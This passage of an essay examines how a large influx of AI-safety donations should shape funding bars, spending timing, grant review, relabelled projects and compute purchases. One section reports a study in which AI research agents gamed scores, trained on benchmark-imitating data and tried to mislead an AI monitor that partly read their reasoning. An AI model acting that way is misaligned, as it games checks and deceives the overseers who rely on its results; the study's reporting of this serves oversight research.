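The bar for AI safety should not fall below the good the same money could do elsewhere. Suppose a donor supports AI safety, with η = 1, and global health, with η = 0.5, and keeps the same bar for both. If the donor grows rich enough to halve that bar, spending on AI safety should double while spending on global health should quadruple. A much larger fortune should therefore raise AI safety's budget but reduce its share of the donor's giving. GiveWell estimates that its top charities prevent a death for about $5,000. A donor who thinks a safety project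 does less good per dollar than those charities should give to them instead.

A low bar can let in projects that make things worse. The Long-Term Future Fund says it would refuse harmful projects at any budget, but funders can only estimate which ones those are. If their estimates are typically off by about 3 points, a project that scores 10 is very unlikely to be harmful, while one that scores 1 has more than a one-in-three chance of being harmful. In AI safety, the harm could come from a careless publication about dangerous capabilities or a clumsy campaign that puts off legislators.

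Weak projects also employ people whose time is worth more to the field than their salaries. If funding a project that scores 3 draws away a manager who would otherwise have run one that scores 10, the field loses, even though each grant looks worthwhile by itself.

A funder that lowers its bar can find it hard to raise it again. Karnofsky hesitated over fifth-tier grants partly because grantees might take them as a long-term commitment. A one-off grant with a clear end date avoids most of this problem.

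### Giving before the Anthropic money

If the bar is about to fall, a dollar does more good now than later. Kaufman made this argument in December 2025 in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, using the example of a charity that would receive $1 million from others that year and $10 million the next. A donor with $200,000 could give it all in the first year or half in each. The second $100,000 would raise the charity's income by 9 per cent if given in the first year, but by only 1 per cent if given in the next. Giving it in the first year would do almost nine times as much good if η = 1, and about three times as much if η = 0.5.

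Kaufman especially favoured groups that would use the money to grow, because he had learned from his own pathogen-detection project that expansion takes time. Suppose $200,000 pays for an operations manager, who lets a group spend another $2 million the next year on work that scores 8. If that $2 million would otherwise go to projects that score 3, the salary does 50 units of good per dollar, more than the best of the ten projects. If the $2 million never arrives, most of that benefit disappears. Kaufman and his wife drew on their savings to give away 81 per cent that year instead of their usual half.

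He acknowledged that Anthropic could fail, that going public could take a long time and that its staff might want to fund other things. Some readers were more doubtful. One guessed that there was an even chance the company would never go public, and another guessed that most people who become rich keep more than they had planned. A third roughly estimated that employees would give about $500 million a year over 20 years, which would only double the funding for effective altruist causes.

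Giving early can be better even if the money is unlikely to come. In Kaufman's example with η = 1, it is better if there is more than about a 10 per cent chance that the $10 million arrives, assuming the charity would otherwise get $1 million again. But the money could fail to arrive because the AI industry had crashed and other donors had cut back too. If the charity then received only $500,000, the saved money would be very valuable, and giving early would be better only if the $10 million had more than a 55 per cent chance of arriving. A donor whose own wealth does not depend on AI has more reason to keep a reserve for that case.

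Anthropic has since gone public, seven months before the June 2027 date that Kaufman took from a prediction market. Most of the shares are still locked up until spring, so people who followed his advice in December 2025 had more than a year's lead.

The choice of cause matters more. A reader pointed out that interpretability research should expect much more funding, while groups campaigning for a pause in AI development probably should not. The bar for those groups may hardly move, so their supporters gain little from hurrying to donate. Woo writes in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that charities for wild animals and other obscure causes could also benefit, which would leave the AI safety bar higher than it would otherwise be.

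Another reader expected Coefficient Giving and GiveWell to have shifted their spending to the years when it does the most good, leaving small donors with little to gain. Coefficient has roughly tripled its AI safety commitments since then, so it seems to agree with Kaufman. But a donor who knows a good group that Coefficient hasn't had time to examine still has an advantage.

### Spending now or saving

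Saving a dollar for a year does more good than spending it if

(1 + r) × (1 − q) × (next year's bar ÷ this year's bar) > 1

where *r* is the return on investments and *q* is the chance that next year will be too late for the money to matter. With a return of 5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of being too late, the bar has to rise by about 6 per cent for saving to win. If new donors halve the bar instead, the saved dollar does less than half as much good.

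Under the same model, the new donors would generally do more good by spreading out their spending than by spending everything at once. Suppose a field that spends $1 billion a year receives a further $9 billion, and η = 1. Spending the $9 billion in one year lowers the bar to 10 per cent of its old level. Spreading it evenly over five years keeps the bar at 36 per cent and does more than twice as much good. Even with a 20 per cent chance each year that the remaining money will come too late to help, spreading it does about 50 per cent more good than spending it all at once. Spending it all at once does more good only if that chance is above roughly 40 per cent a year.

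Published models disagree about how fast donors should spend. Cook and Corlouer recommend spending between 5 and 35 per cent of capital a year, compared with the 3 per cent or less they thought donors were spending in 2022. In their medium-difficulty case, donors should spend about 30 per cent a year if there is an even chance of AI that matches humans at most tasks by 2030, and about 12 per cent if that date is 2040. When Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6 per cent. In the model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate stays below 5 per cent even if AI advances quickly, though its author says the model is wrong.

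If Anthropic's founders set aside a tenth of their $112 billion pledge for AI safety, spending 5 per cent of that money a year would give the field $0.56 billion, and spending 35 per cent would give it $3.9 billion. Forecasts for general AI have moved earlier. Cook and Corlouer cited a median of 2040 from the forecasting site Metaculus in October 2022. By July 2026 Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system.

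Their model treats returns as constant over time, although they suspected that a lack of grantmakers and large projects was temporarily limiting what money could do. Spending that removes such limits should come early, even if most of the money is spent later. They considered the model's biggest weakness to be that it ignores research funded by others.

There is also a case for holding some money in reserve, because donors could spend it quickly on whatever looks most useful if a clear warning shows that powerful AI is about a year away. Being able to spend 20 per cent of the capital in that last year raised expected success in the model by 56 per cent. But Cook expected late money to buy very little research, and the prospect of a warning also increased early spending in the model.

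Small charitable funds are poorly suited to holding such reserves. The Long-Term Future Fund spreads money over months but not years, because it cannot take the investment risks that a wealthy individual can and its donors dislike slow payouts. After an unexpectedly large gift, it would look for more applications and lower its funding bar. Donors who want to save can do so themselves and give when the bar is higher.

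The right time to fund work also depends on the type of work. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* argues that detailed plans using existing safety techniques will probably be most valuable if AI advances quickly. A strong safety community in China is worth more if progress is slow, because building one will probably take a long time. The time needed is a reason to start funding it early, even for a donor who expects most of its value to come later.

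## Weak and relabelled projects when money is plentiful

A funder that lowers its bar accepts weaker projects on purpose. It can also accept them by mistake, because plentiful money changes who applies and how they describe their work. Some people propose weak projects because money is easy to get. Others take work they would have done anyway and relabel it as AI safety to get funding. Still others do work that makes AI systems more powerful and claim that it reduces risk.

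A weak project wastes the grant and its staff's time. A relabelled project may be excellent research, but the grant adds little if the group would have done the same work without it. Funding capabilities work can leave the world worse off than not spending the money. A reviewer who asks only whether the research is good will catch many weak projects but few relabelled ones and little of the capabilities work.

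### How easy money changes the applicant pool

Economists call it adverse selection when an offer attracts weak applicants more than strong ones. Suppose reviewers accept 80 per cent of good proposals and 20 per cent of weak ones. With 50 good and 50 weak applicants, they fund 40 good projects and 10 weak ones. If the number of weak applicants quadruples to 200, reviewers with the same acceptance rates fund 40 of each.

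The reviewers now have 250 proposals instead of 100, so they spend 40 per cent as long on each. If that lowers their acceptance rate for good proposals to 70 per cent and raises it for weak ones to 30 per cent, most of the grants go to weak projects.

| Situation | Good applicants | Weak applicants | Good grants | Weak grants | Share of grants that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few weak applicants | 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
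| Weak applicants quadruple | 50 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Reviewers are also rushed | 50 | 200 | 35 | 60 | 37% |
| Reviewers accept half at random | 50 | 200 | 25 | 100 | 20% |

Between the first row and the third, spending almost doubles while the number of good projects falls from 40 to 35. A funder that published only its total spending would seem to be growing quickly.

The general rule is

good grants ÷ weak grants = (good applicants ÷ weak applicants) × (acceptance rate for good ÷ acceptance rate for weak)

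The careful reviewers accept good proposals at 4 times the rate of weak ones, and the rushed reviewers at 2.3 times the rate. With four weak applicants for every good one, reviewers would have to accept good proposals at 16 times the rate of weak ones to bring the share of good grants back to 80 per cent. They could do that by accepting 80 per cent of good proposals and only 5 per cent of weak ones.

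The example assumes that money attracts only weak applicants. If good applicants also quadrupled, the share would stay at 80 per cent as long as reviewers had enough time. Weak applicants probably respond more to new money, because many strong researchers already have funding or a job they like. Rushed reviewing also encourages weak applicants, since one whose chances rise from 20 to 30 per cent has more reason to apply.

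The evidence on applications to AI safety funders is thin. MATS and Manifund's essay prize both turned away many weak entries in 2026, but one year's experience cannot show whether applications are getting worse. The Long-Term Future Fund noticed better applications in 2023, when money was short. This fits the theory that plentiful money attracts weaker projects, but it also fits the simpler explanation that good projects had lost their FTX money and were looking for another funder.

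### Safety tests that track capability

Capabilities work passes most easily as safety work when the measure of safety rises with capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this for benchmarks, the standard tests used to score models. They combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score per model. This score is the weighted sum of results that varies most between models, and it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation. They then compared how the models ranked on capability with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

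| Benchmark | What it should test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally | 0.33 |
| Tree of Attacks | Resisting automated attempts to break safeguards | −0.43 |
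| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the benchmarks in the top four rows look like additional capability tests. A grantee could raise its scores on them by training a larger model.

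Ren and colleagues name "optimizing grant applications" as one reason researchers present capability gains as safety. But they have no data on grants, so their results show that relabelling would be easy, not how common it is. They also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research, which goes well beyond what correlations between test scores can support.

A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. If larger models really do repeat fewer misconceptions, that is an improvement, but AI companies will pay for it anyway. Donors' money is more useful for the problems in the bottom rows of the table, which get worse as models improve.

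Later studies mostly support the 2024 result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Rankings on benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024. Refusal tests were an exception, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

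Many safety benchmarks also overlap. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three underlying abilities explained 77 per cent of the variation. A funder that paid for all eight might have bought only three separate measurements.

What a benchmark measures depends heavily on how it turns answers into a score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an AI agent's actions show unsafe behaviour. A program that always answers "unsafe" gets an official score of 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Models' official scores had a correlation of 0.76 with their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records they correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU.

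Safety benchmarks need not track general capability. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites one, MASK, on which honesty did not correlate with general capability. But many benchmarks start from a vague idea of safety. Only 38 per cent of those reviewed in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard.

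### Relabelling in climate aid and nanotechnology

Researchers have measured relabelling most thoroughly in climate aid. Rich countries promised poor ones "new and additional" money for climate change, and most report it by marking which of their own aid projects have climate aims. They mark a project "principal" if it would not exist without its climate aim and "significant" if climate was a secondary aim. No outside body checks the marks systematically.

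Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, searched the descriptions of 636,962 projects for climate keywords and read some of them to refine the results. Donors had marked 10,414 of the projects as climate aid, including a Belgian festival of love films. Of the marked projects, 41 per cent were relevant, 31 per cent clearly were not, and the rest had descriptions too short to judge.

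In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) read the descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had marked as adaptation to climate change in 2012, instead of searching for keywords. They found that 66 per cent did not explicitly aim at adaptation, and that only $2.35 billion of the $10.1 billion claimed was genuine adaptation aid. In *Are international climate aid really climate-related?*, Bayramoglu, Neumann-Noel and Dequet (2023) used software and reading to check 63,195 projects from 2002 to 2018, and judged 48.6 per cent unrelated to climate.

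These shares may be somewhat too high, because aid officials may know things about a project that its public description leaves out. Many of the projects that Weikmans and colleagues rejected were ordinary environmental projects, which suggests that the staff marking them honestly misunderstood the category. But Michaelowa and Michaelowa found that political factors also systematically influenced the marking. Bayramoglu and colleagues found evidence of an electoral motive, but only among the less wealthy donor countries.

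The most direct evidence that donors relabel existing work comes from Australia. *Assessing Australia's allocation of climate adaptation aid* (Wood and Leng, 2025) followed individual projects from year to year. Australia's adaptation aid rose sharply from 2019 while its total aid did not, partly because officials re-marked projects previously classed as unrelated to climate. Before 2019, projects in the countries most vulnerable to climate change were more likely to be marked "significant". Afterwards they were less likely to be, so the mark no longer showed where the need was greatest.

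Across all donors, aid marked "principal" roughly tripled between 2009 and 2021, while aid under the looser "significant" label rose elevenfold, according to Devex, a development news site. AI safety funders could expect something similar if they accepted any project "relevant to safety" instead of asking how it reduces a particular risk.

Good work can also go unlabelled. Michaelowa and Michaelowa found 3,254 unmarked projects that helped to cut emissions, more than the 2,798 marked ones. AI safety probably has the same gap, since counts of the field leave out much of the work in universities.

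Unlike governments, which relabel aid to get credit for keeping a promise, researchers relabel their work to get money. American nanotechnology is closer to this second kind of relabelling. President Clinton launched a national initiative in 2000, and yearly federal spending under it rose from about $460 million in 2001 to about $1.9 billion in 2010. Chemists and materials scientists had long studied structures a few billionths of a metre across, so many could adopt the new name without changing their research. The management scholar Stina Grodal traced the field from 1984 to 2005 and found that its early promoters first stretched the definition to win support, then tried to narrow it after scientists and companies with looser ties to the field had adopted the label. Her study does not count projects, so it gives no share to compare with the climate figures.

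### When a lenient funder does better

Stricter reviewing also rejects more good projects. If reviewers with 50 good and 200 weak proposals become so strict that they accept half of the good ones and 5 per cent of the weak ones, they fund 25 good projects and 10 weak ones. The share of good grants rises from 50 to 71 per cent, but 15 fewer good projects are funded.

Whether that is worth it depends on the funding bar. Suppose each project costs $1 million, and a good one does 10 units of good while a weak one does 1. The lenient reviewers fund 45 more projects than the strict ones, and those extra projects do an average of 4 units each. The funder should therefore be strict if its bar is 5 units per $1 million, but lenient if its bar is 3, which a much larger budget might justify. If weak projects do slight harm, scoring −1, the average falls to 2.7 and the funder should be strict in both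 cases.

The good proposals that strict reviewers reject will often come from newcomers, because people with years in the field can much more easily make an ordinary project sound like safety work.

Relabelling can also bring able people into the field. Suppose a funder gives ten university groups $300,000 each for work they would have done anyway, and three of them choose a real safety problem for their next project. The funder has paid $1 million for each group that moved into safety, which may be cheaper than training a research leader from the start. The funder loses this benefit if the groups return to their old subject when the money runs out, so it should check what they work on next.

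Broad definitions also let funders support work that later proves useful in unexpected ways. Researchers who studied how tiny changes to a picture fool an image classifier were not thinking about chatbots, yet the automated search for text that breaks a chatbot's safeguards closely resembles their method. Ren and colleagues found that resistance to either attack does not rise with capability. A funder that had required a link to language models would have turned the image research down. This is a reason to fund some broad research, but the donor still has to ask whether a government or company would pay for it anyway.

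### What the defences cost in reviewers' time

Staged grants give a project a small sum first and the rest after a second review. The 40 good and 40 weak projects that careful reviewers fund from the larger pool would each get $200,000 of their $1 million first. If the second review is as accurate as the first, 32 good projects and 8 weak ones continue, and the share of good ones returns to 80 per cent. The total cost is $48 million instead of $80 million. The reviewers do 80 reviews on top of the original 250, about a third more work.

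Staging grants helps less if reviewers misjudge the same weak projects twice. Six months of results should make that less likely. But few experienced people will leave a secure job for a six-month grant, so staging suits individuals and small pilots better than a new organization that has to hire senior staff.

Paid trials test a person in the same way. Trying out 80 candidates for a month at $10,000 each costs only $800,000, but if each needs ten hours of supervision, that takes 800 hours, or about five months of one researcher's time. That time has to come from senior people, who are already in short supply in the field.

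Retrospective funding, such as a prize, pays only for finished work. It saves reviewers from reading proposals for projects that never succeed, but it favours people who can afford to wait for the money. It also invites relabelling, since people can describe their old papers as safety research. To avoid this, the funder has to announce what it will pay for before the work begins.

Publishing the reasons for each grant takes fairly little time. Three hours on each of Coefficient Giving's 226 AI safety grants in 2025 would have come to about 680 hours, or four months of one person's time. Outsiders who know a research group could then point out that it was already doing the work, but applicants would also learn what to write in their proposals.

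Reviews of past grants take longer to become useful, because research needs time to produce results. If two outside experts each spent ten hours on each grant, reviewing a tenth of those 226 grants would take about 460 hours.

Checking labels takes much less expertise than judging research. Five authors and two assistants rechecked the labels on the 5,200 adaptation projects using only public descriptions. Wood and Leng's approach would suit AI safety even better. An auditor could compare a group's papers from before and after its first safety grant and check whether anything besides the introductions changed.

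Funders can also ask anyone proposing a safety benchmark to report how closely its scores track model capability. This takes reviewers almost no time, and Desai and colleagues have published their scores so that others can easily test a new benchmark. The applicant needs to test enough models for the correlation to be reliable, though. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models.

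## Buying compute with safety money

Computing power, or compute, takes fewer reviewers and trained researchers to fund and use than grants for people do, so it looks like an easy use for a large sum. A safety group can rent 1,000 high-end AI chips for a year for about $34 million without training anybody first. The quality of the resulting research depends on who plans the experiments and checks the results. AI agents can now do some of the planning, but the best-documented example is so cheap that it would use up very little of the new money.

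### What researchers need compute for

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. GPU memory has to hold the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, which usually take two bytes each. A model with 2 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes and fits on one Nvidia H100, a common chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with 72 billion parameters needs 144 gigabytes, so it needs at least two H100s. Training a model usually takes several times more memory than running it.

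Interpretability researchers run a model on large amounts of text, record its internal calculations and often train a second model to find patterns in the recordings. Alignment researchers repeatedly retrain models to see which methods change the models' behaviour. Both groups need access to the parameters, so researchers outside the AI companies mostly work with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

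Evaluators need compute because dangerous behaviour may be rare. If a model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, which costs $12,000 at $4 a run. For behaviour that occurs once in a million runs, the same test costs $12 million. Few other kinds of safety work could spend that much with so few staff.

Researchers get compute in four main ways. Renting GPUs from a cloud company gives them the most freedom. They can also pay, or receive credits, to use an AI company's models, but the company runs the models itself and usually returns only the answers. Universities and nonprofits run shared clusters, which are often free but have queues. Governments allocate time on public and donated machines to researchers who apply.

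### The price of 1,000 GPUs

A thousand GPUs running all year use 8.76 million GPU-hours, which cost $22 million at $2.50 an hour. That was a fair price for an H100 on a one-year contract in April 2026, when SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* showed a range of $2.10 to $2.70. Renting on demand, without a contract, costs more. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median list price of $3.92 for early November, which would raise the bill to $34 million.

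| Chip and terms | Price per hour | 1,000 chips for a year | Researchers for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (older), on demand | $1.94 | $17M | 57 |
| H100, one-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $21M | 69 |
| H100, reserved, November 2026 | $3.26 | $29M | 95 |
| H100, on demand, November 2026 | $3.92 | $34M | 114 |
| H200 (more memory), on demand | $4.61 | $40M | 135 |
| B200 (newer), on demand | $7.99 | $70M | 233 |

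The last column assumes that a researcher costs $300,000 a year, including a $200,000 salary and 50 per cent overhead. One researcher therefore costs about as much as nine H100s. Large buyers may pay less, since Sarı's index leaves out negotiated contracts. Buyers can also save by comparing providers, because list prices for an H200 ran from $2.09 an hour at one provider to $13.78 at Microsoft, though these offers differ in more than price.

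GPU rents fell for about two years and then rose. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, puts the average H100 rent at $6.62 in late 2023 and $2.79 in July 2025. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026 and that one-year contract prices rose almost 40 per cent between October 2025 and March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that H200 rents had climbed 160 per cent since January and H100 rents 35 per cent.

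These increases reduce how much compute a multi-year grant can buy if its compute budget is fixed in dollars. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. A group that had budgeted at the old price can now rent 14 per cent fewer hours. A funder could avoid this by reserving chips for several grantees at once, but would lose money if rents fell again.

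A buyer may also struggle to find the chips. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30 per cent of H100 listings and 15 per cent of B200 listings in early November. Many of the others gave no stock status, so the real shares could be higher.

### How much compute outside groups have

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs a free cluster of 256 A100s for safety researchers. Oracle's cloud hosts it, according to *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation*. Renting that many A100s at November's median price would cost $4.4 million a year. CAIS limits jobs to 48 hours unless staff agree to more, and gives lower priority to runs that need many GPUs, according to its *New Project Approval Form*. In September 2025, the only new outside users CAIS accepted were researchers with safety grants from Schmidt Sciences.

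The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gives projects both cash and compute. At its launch in 2025, the UK government promised up to £5 million of Amazon cloud credits. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated this October) lists Amazon's price as $5.97 an hour for each H100 rented in prepaid blocks. At that price, the full £5 million would rent about 130 H100s for a year, or about two for each of the 60 projects. Canada's part of the programme gave four projects $165,000 each for a year plus compute, according to CIFAR (2026), a Canadian research institute.

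The US National AI Research Resource is larger but serves every field of science. Its pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in two and a half years (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Companies contribute in kind, including cloud services from Amazon and models from Anthropic, according to *Government Technology*. The National Science Foundation's new $35 million award pays for five years of coordination, training and support, so it buys few additional chips.

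For comparison, Harvard's Kempner Institute can reserve nearly 400 H200s for a single project and says very few universities can match that. Renting that many would cost about $16 million a year. A donor who paid for 1,000 H100s would therefore give safety researchers more compute than almost any university can offer one team. Many safety groups also rent GPUs with ordinary grant money, so these programmes are only part of the supply.

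The evidence of unmet demand is mixed. The Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, but applicants wanted salaries as well as compute. The institute promised another round for this summer, but by August a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The Center for AI Safety paused applications to its compute cluster in 2025 because of limited capacity, according to its *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* form.

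Most MATS fellows spent far less on compute than their old budgets allowed. The new budget of $24,000 is enough to run three H100s continuously for 12 weeks. The compute shortage is probably worst for experienced teams that need dozens or hundreds of GPUs for weeks, which is too much for the free cluster and too expensive for a typical academic grant.

### AI agents as researchers

If people have to design every experiment, extra GPUs soon stand idle. AI agents could turn money into research without waiting for new staff. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) is the most detailed test of this so far. The study, done mostly at Anthropic in August, used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that would reduce ten known failures, such as deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks.

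Four agents surveyed the published research on each failure. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one H200. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their scores and code before trying again.

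The score measured what share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the new training closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues used a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it failed to improve the result on at least one benchmark. They also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

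The agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, according to Anthropic. For all ten failures, the best method also beat the untreated model on a benchmark the agents had not seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

To compare the agents with people, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the agents could test and revise about 150 methods per failure, while each researcher submitted an idea without seeing any results.

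The agents' advantage also depends on which people they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic's chart shows the agents closing 85 per cent of the gap and the researchers 20 per cent, but the researchers' figure is an average of six researchers' proposals. The agents' best method did only about 20 per cent better than the best human proposal.

The agents' clearest advantage is cost. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while Chen and colleagues paid their researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, and an H200 for each would add about $1,100 at current prices. A full search for one failure therefore costs roughly $2,000, excluding the monitors and scoring, compared with $2,400 for two researchers working eight hours.

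At that price, $22 million would pay for more than 10,000 searches, and the study covered only ten failures. Work like this cannot absorb much money until the field has far more problems with reliable tests. Harder problems would cost more. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, and studying those would take many long, expensive runs.

### What the agents still leave to people

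People chose the ten failures, picked and checked the benchmarks, and wrote the rules. Benchmarks also need replacing as models improve and the tests become too easy. The agents had no benchmark to optimize against for failures that nobody had discovered or learned to measure.

Choosing a method within a defined problem seems to need less human help. Chen and colleagues gave agents a researcher's idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. But the agents mostly refined known techniques. On the flattery problem, 98 per cent of their methods retrained the model on its own answers, as earlier published work had done. When the researchers required agents to propose more unusual methods, one did much better in a simulated audit and the other did worse.

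The monitors also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method in the hope of a lucky score. In ten, it used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the methods the study reports came from cheating. But the monitors relied partly on reading the agents' reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this may not work with future models.

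Checking the methods could cost far more than the research. A 48-hour search produces roughly 150 methods, at about $14 each in model fees and GPU time. If a person paid $150 an hour spent an hour checking each one, the check would cost about 11 times as much as the method. At that pace, reading all 1,601 would take one person about ten months. People could save time by reading only the best few for each failure, but they would depend on the scores to pick them.

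The study has other limits. Its benchmarks only approximate how models behave in real use, and the team did not test whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. The recruited researchers averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, and stronger ones might have done better. Anthropic also sells the model it was testing, but it has published the code, so outsiders can repeat most of the work.

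### Compute without enough people

A simple model shows how the value of extra compute depends on the number of people:

research = people^(1−a) × compute^a

Here *a* measures how much the work depends on compute. If *a* is 0.2, ten times as much compute with the same staff produces 1.6 times as much research, and the last dollar spent on compute does 16 per cent as much good as before. If *a* is 0.5, research rises to 3.2 times its previous level and the last dollar does 32 per cent as much good. Both values are illustrative. Agents that plan their own experiments should raise *a*, especially in work with clear tests.

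In the model, a group that can hire at a steady wage does best by spending a share *a* of its budget on compute. If *a* is 0.2, a group with $10 million would spend $2 million on compute, enough for about 58 H100s. If the group cannot find good staff, buying more chips may still be better than leaving the money unspent, but each extra chip will add less than the last.

Some research needs access that a donor cannot buy. Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 retrain a stronger model, an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the retraining had closed 65 per cent of the safety gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. No cloud company rents out unreleased versions of Claude. Independent researchers can run similar experiments on open-weight models, but the results may not hold for the most advanced systems.

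### Side effects of the spending

Safety research can speed up capabilities, and automated research may do so especially easily. An agent that improves a model's scores on safety benchmarks could also improve its coding or mathematics scores if someone swapped the benchmarks. Publishing the code adds to this risk, though probably only a little, because the leading AI companies have the same models and much more compute. Smaller developers might gain more from the code.

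Money spent on compute also goes to the companies whose products worry safety donors. An agent that runs all year with its own H200 costs about $75,000, of which 46 per cent goes to the AI company and the rest to the cloud provider. If an Anthropic employee's donation pays for Claude, part of it returns to Anthropic as revenue. The sums are too small to change these companies' plans. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year would add about 1 per cent to the $3 billion or more that Nebius expects to earn in 2026, and Nebius is not one of the largest cloud companies.

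The bigger problem is independence. A group that relies on a company for free access to the models it tests can lose that access after an unwelcome report. A donor can remove the subsidy by paying the normal price, but the company can still refuse to serve the group.

### Credits and cash

Companies often give compute as credits, which count as large donations but are worth less than cash. Suppose an AI company gives a group $1 million of credits, and the group had planned to buy $200,000 of the same service. The group saves $200,000 and gets $800,000 of extra use it would not have paid for. If it values the extra use at 30 cents on the dollar, the credits are worth $440,000 to the group. If running the model costs the company 40 per cent of the list price, the company spends $400,000.

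Credits can also buy less compute than cash. At Amazon's price for H100s, $1 million of credits rents a third fewer hours than $1 million in cash would at the median price. Credits cannot pay salaries either, so they are most useful to groups that already have staff and would otherwise pay for the same service, such as evaluators testing the provider's models.

OpenAI's $1 billion commitment to cyber-defence in September is the largest example. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes it as subsidised access to OpenAI's security tools, with training and technical support. It is for organizations such as water utilities, electricity grid operators, local governments and community banks. The company is funding it separately from the OpenAI Foundation's grants.

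Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak* reports that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. About 2,000 organizations already had access to the tools. If that many shared the credits equally, each would need to use $500,000 in credits to meet that timeline, which is a lot for a small water company. An earlier offer to states and utilities, made after attacks on water systems, was worth up to $1 million in total.

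The programme may well prevent attacks, and credits suit it because the recipients need the tools more than they need researchers. But counting it alongside the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects donors to give to AI safety in 2026 would raise the total by more than half, even though the programme would pay for almost no additional safety research.

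## Political and advocacy spending

Political campaigns can absorb large sums with few staff because they buy services from television stations, streaming services and polling firms, which sell to almost anyone who pays. A committee with a dozen employees can spend $10 million in a month. Public First, a network that wants stricter AI rules, says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 US midterm elections. At $300,000 a person, the same money would have employed 210 researchers for a year, equal to about a third of the 620 technical staff counted in 2025.

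The benefit of this spending is less clear. Studies of campaigns suggest it works best in primaries, in votes on ballot measures and in blocking bills. Those could use hundreds of millions of dollars, but probably not billions a year.

### What US law allows

An individual can give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election, so such gifts add up slowly. Anthropic employees made 80 gifts to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress, but these totaled only $263,000, according to Transformer's campaign finance tracker. Employees can also give up to $5,000 a year to their company's political action committee (PAC), which passes the money on to candidates. Anthropic registered a PAC in April, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), and the tracker lists about $360,000 in staff gifts to it.

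A super PAC can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections, as long as it gives nothing to candidates and does not coordinate its advertising with them. A 501(c)(4) group does not have to publish its donors' names. It can lobby and run issue ads, which discuss a politician or a policy without telling people how to vote.

| Channel | Limit on each donor | What the money can buy |
|---|---|---|
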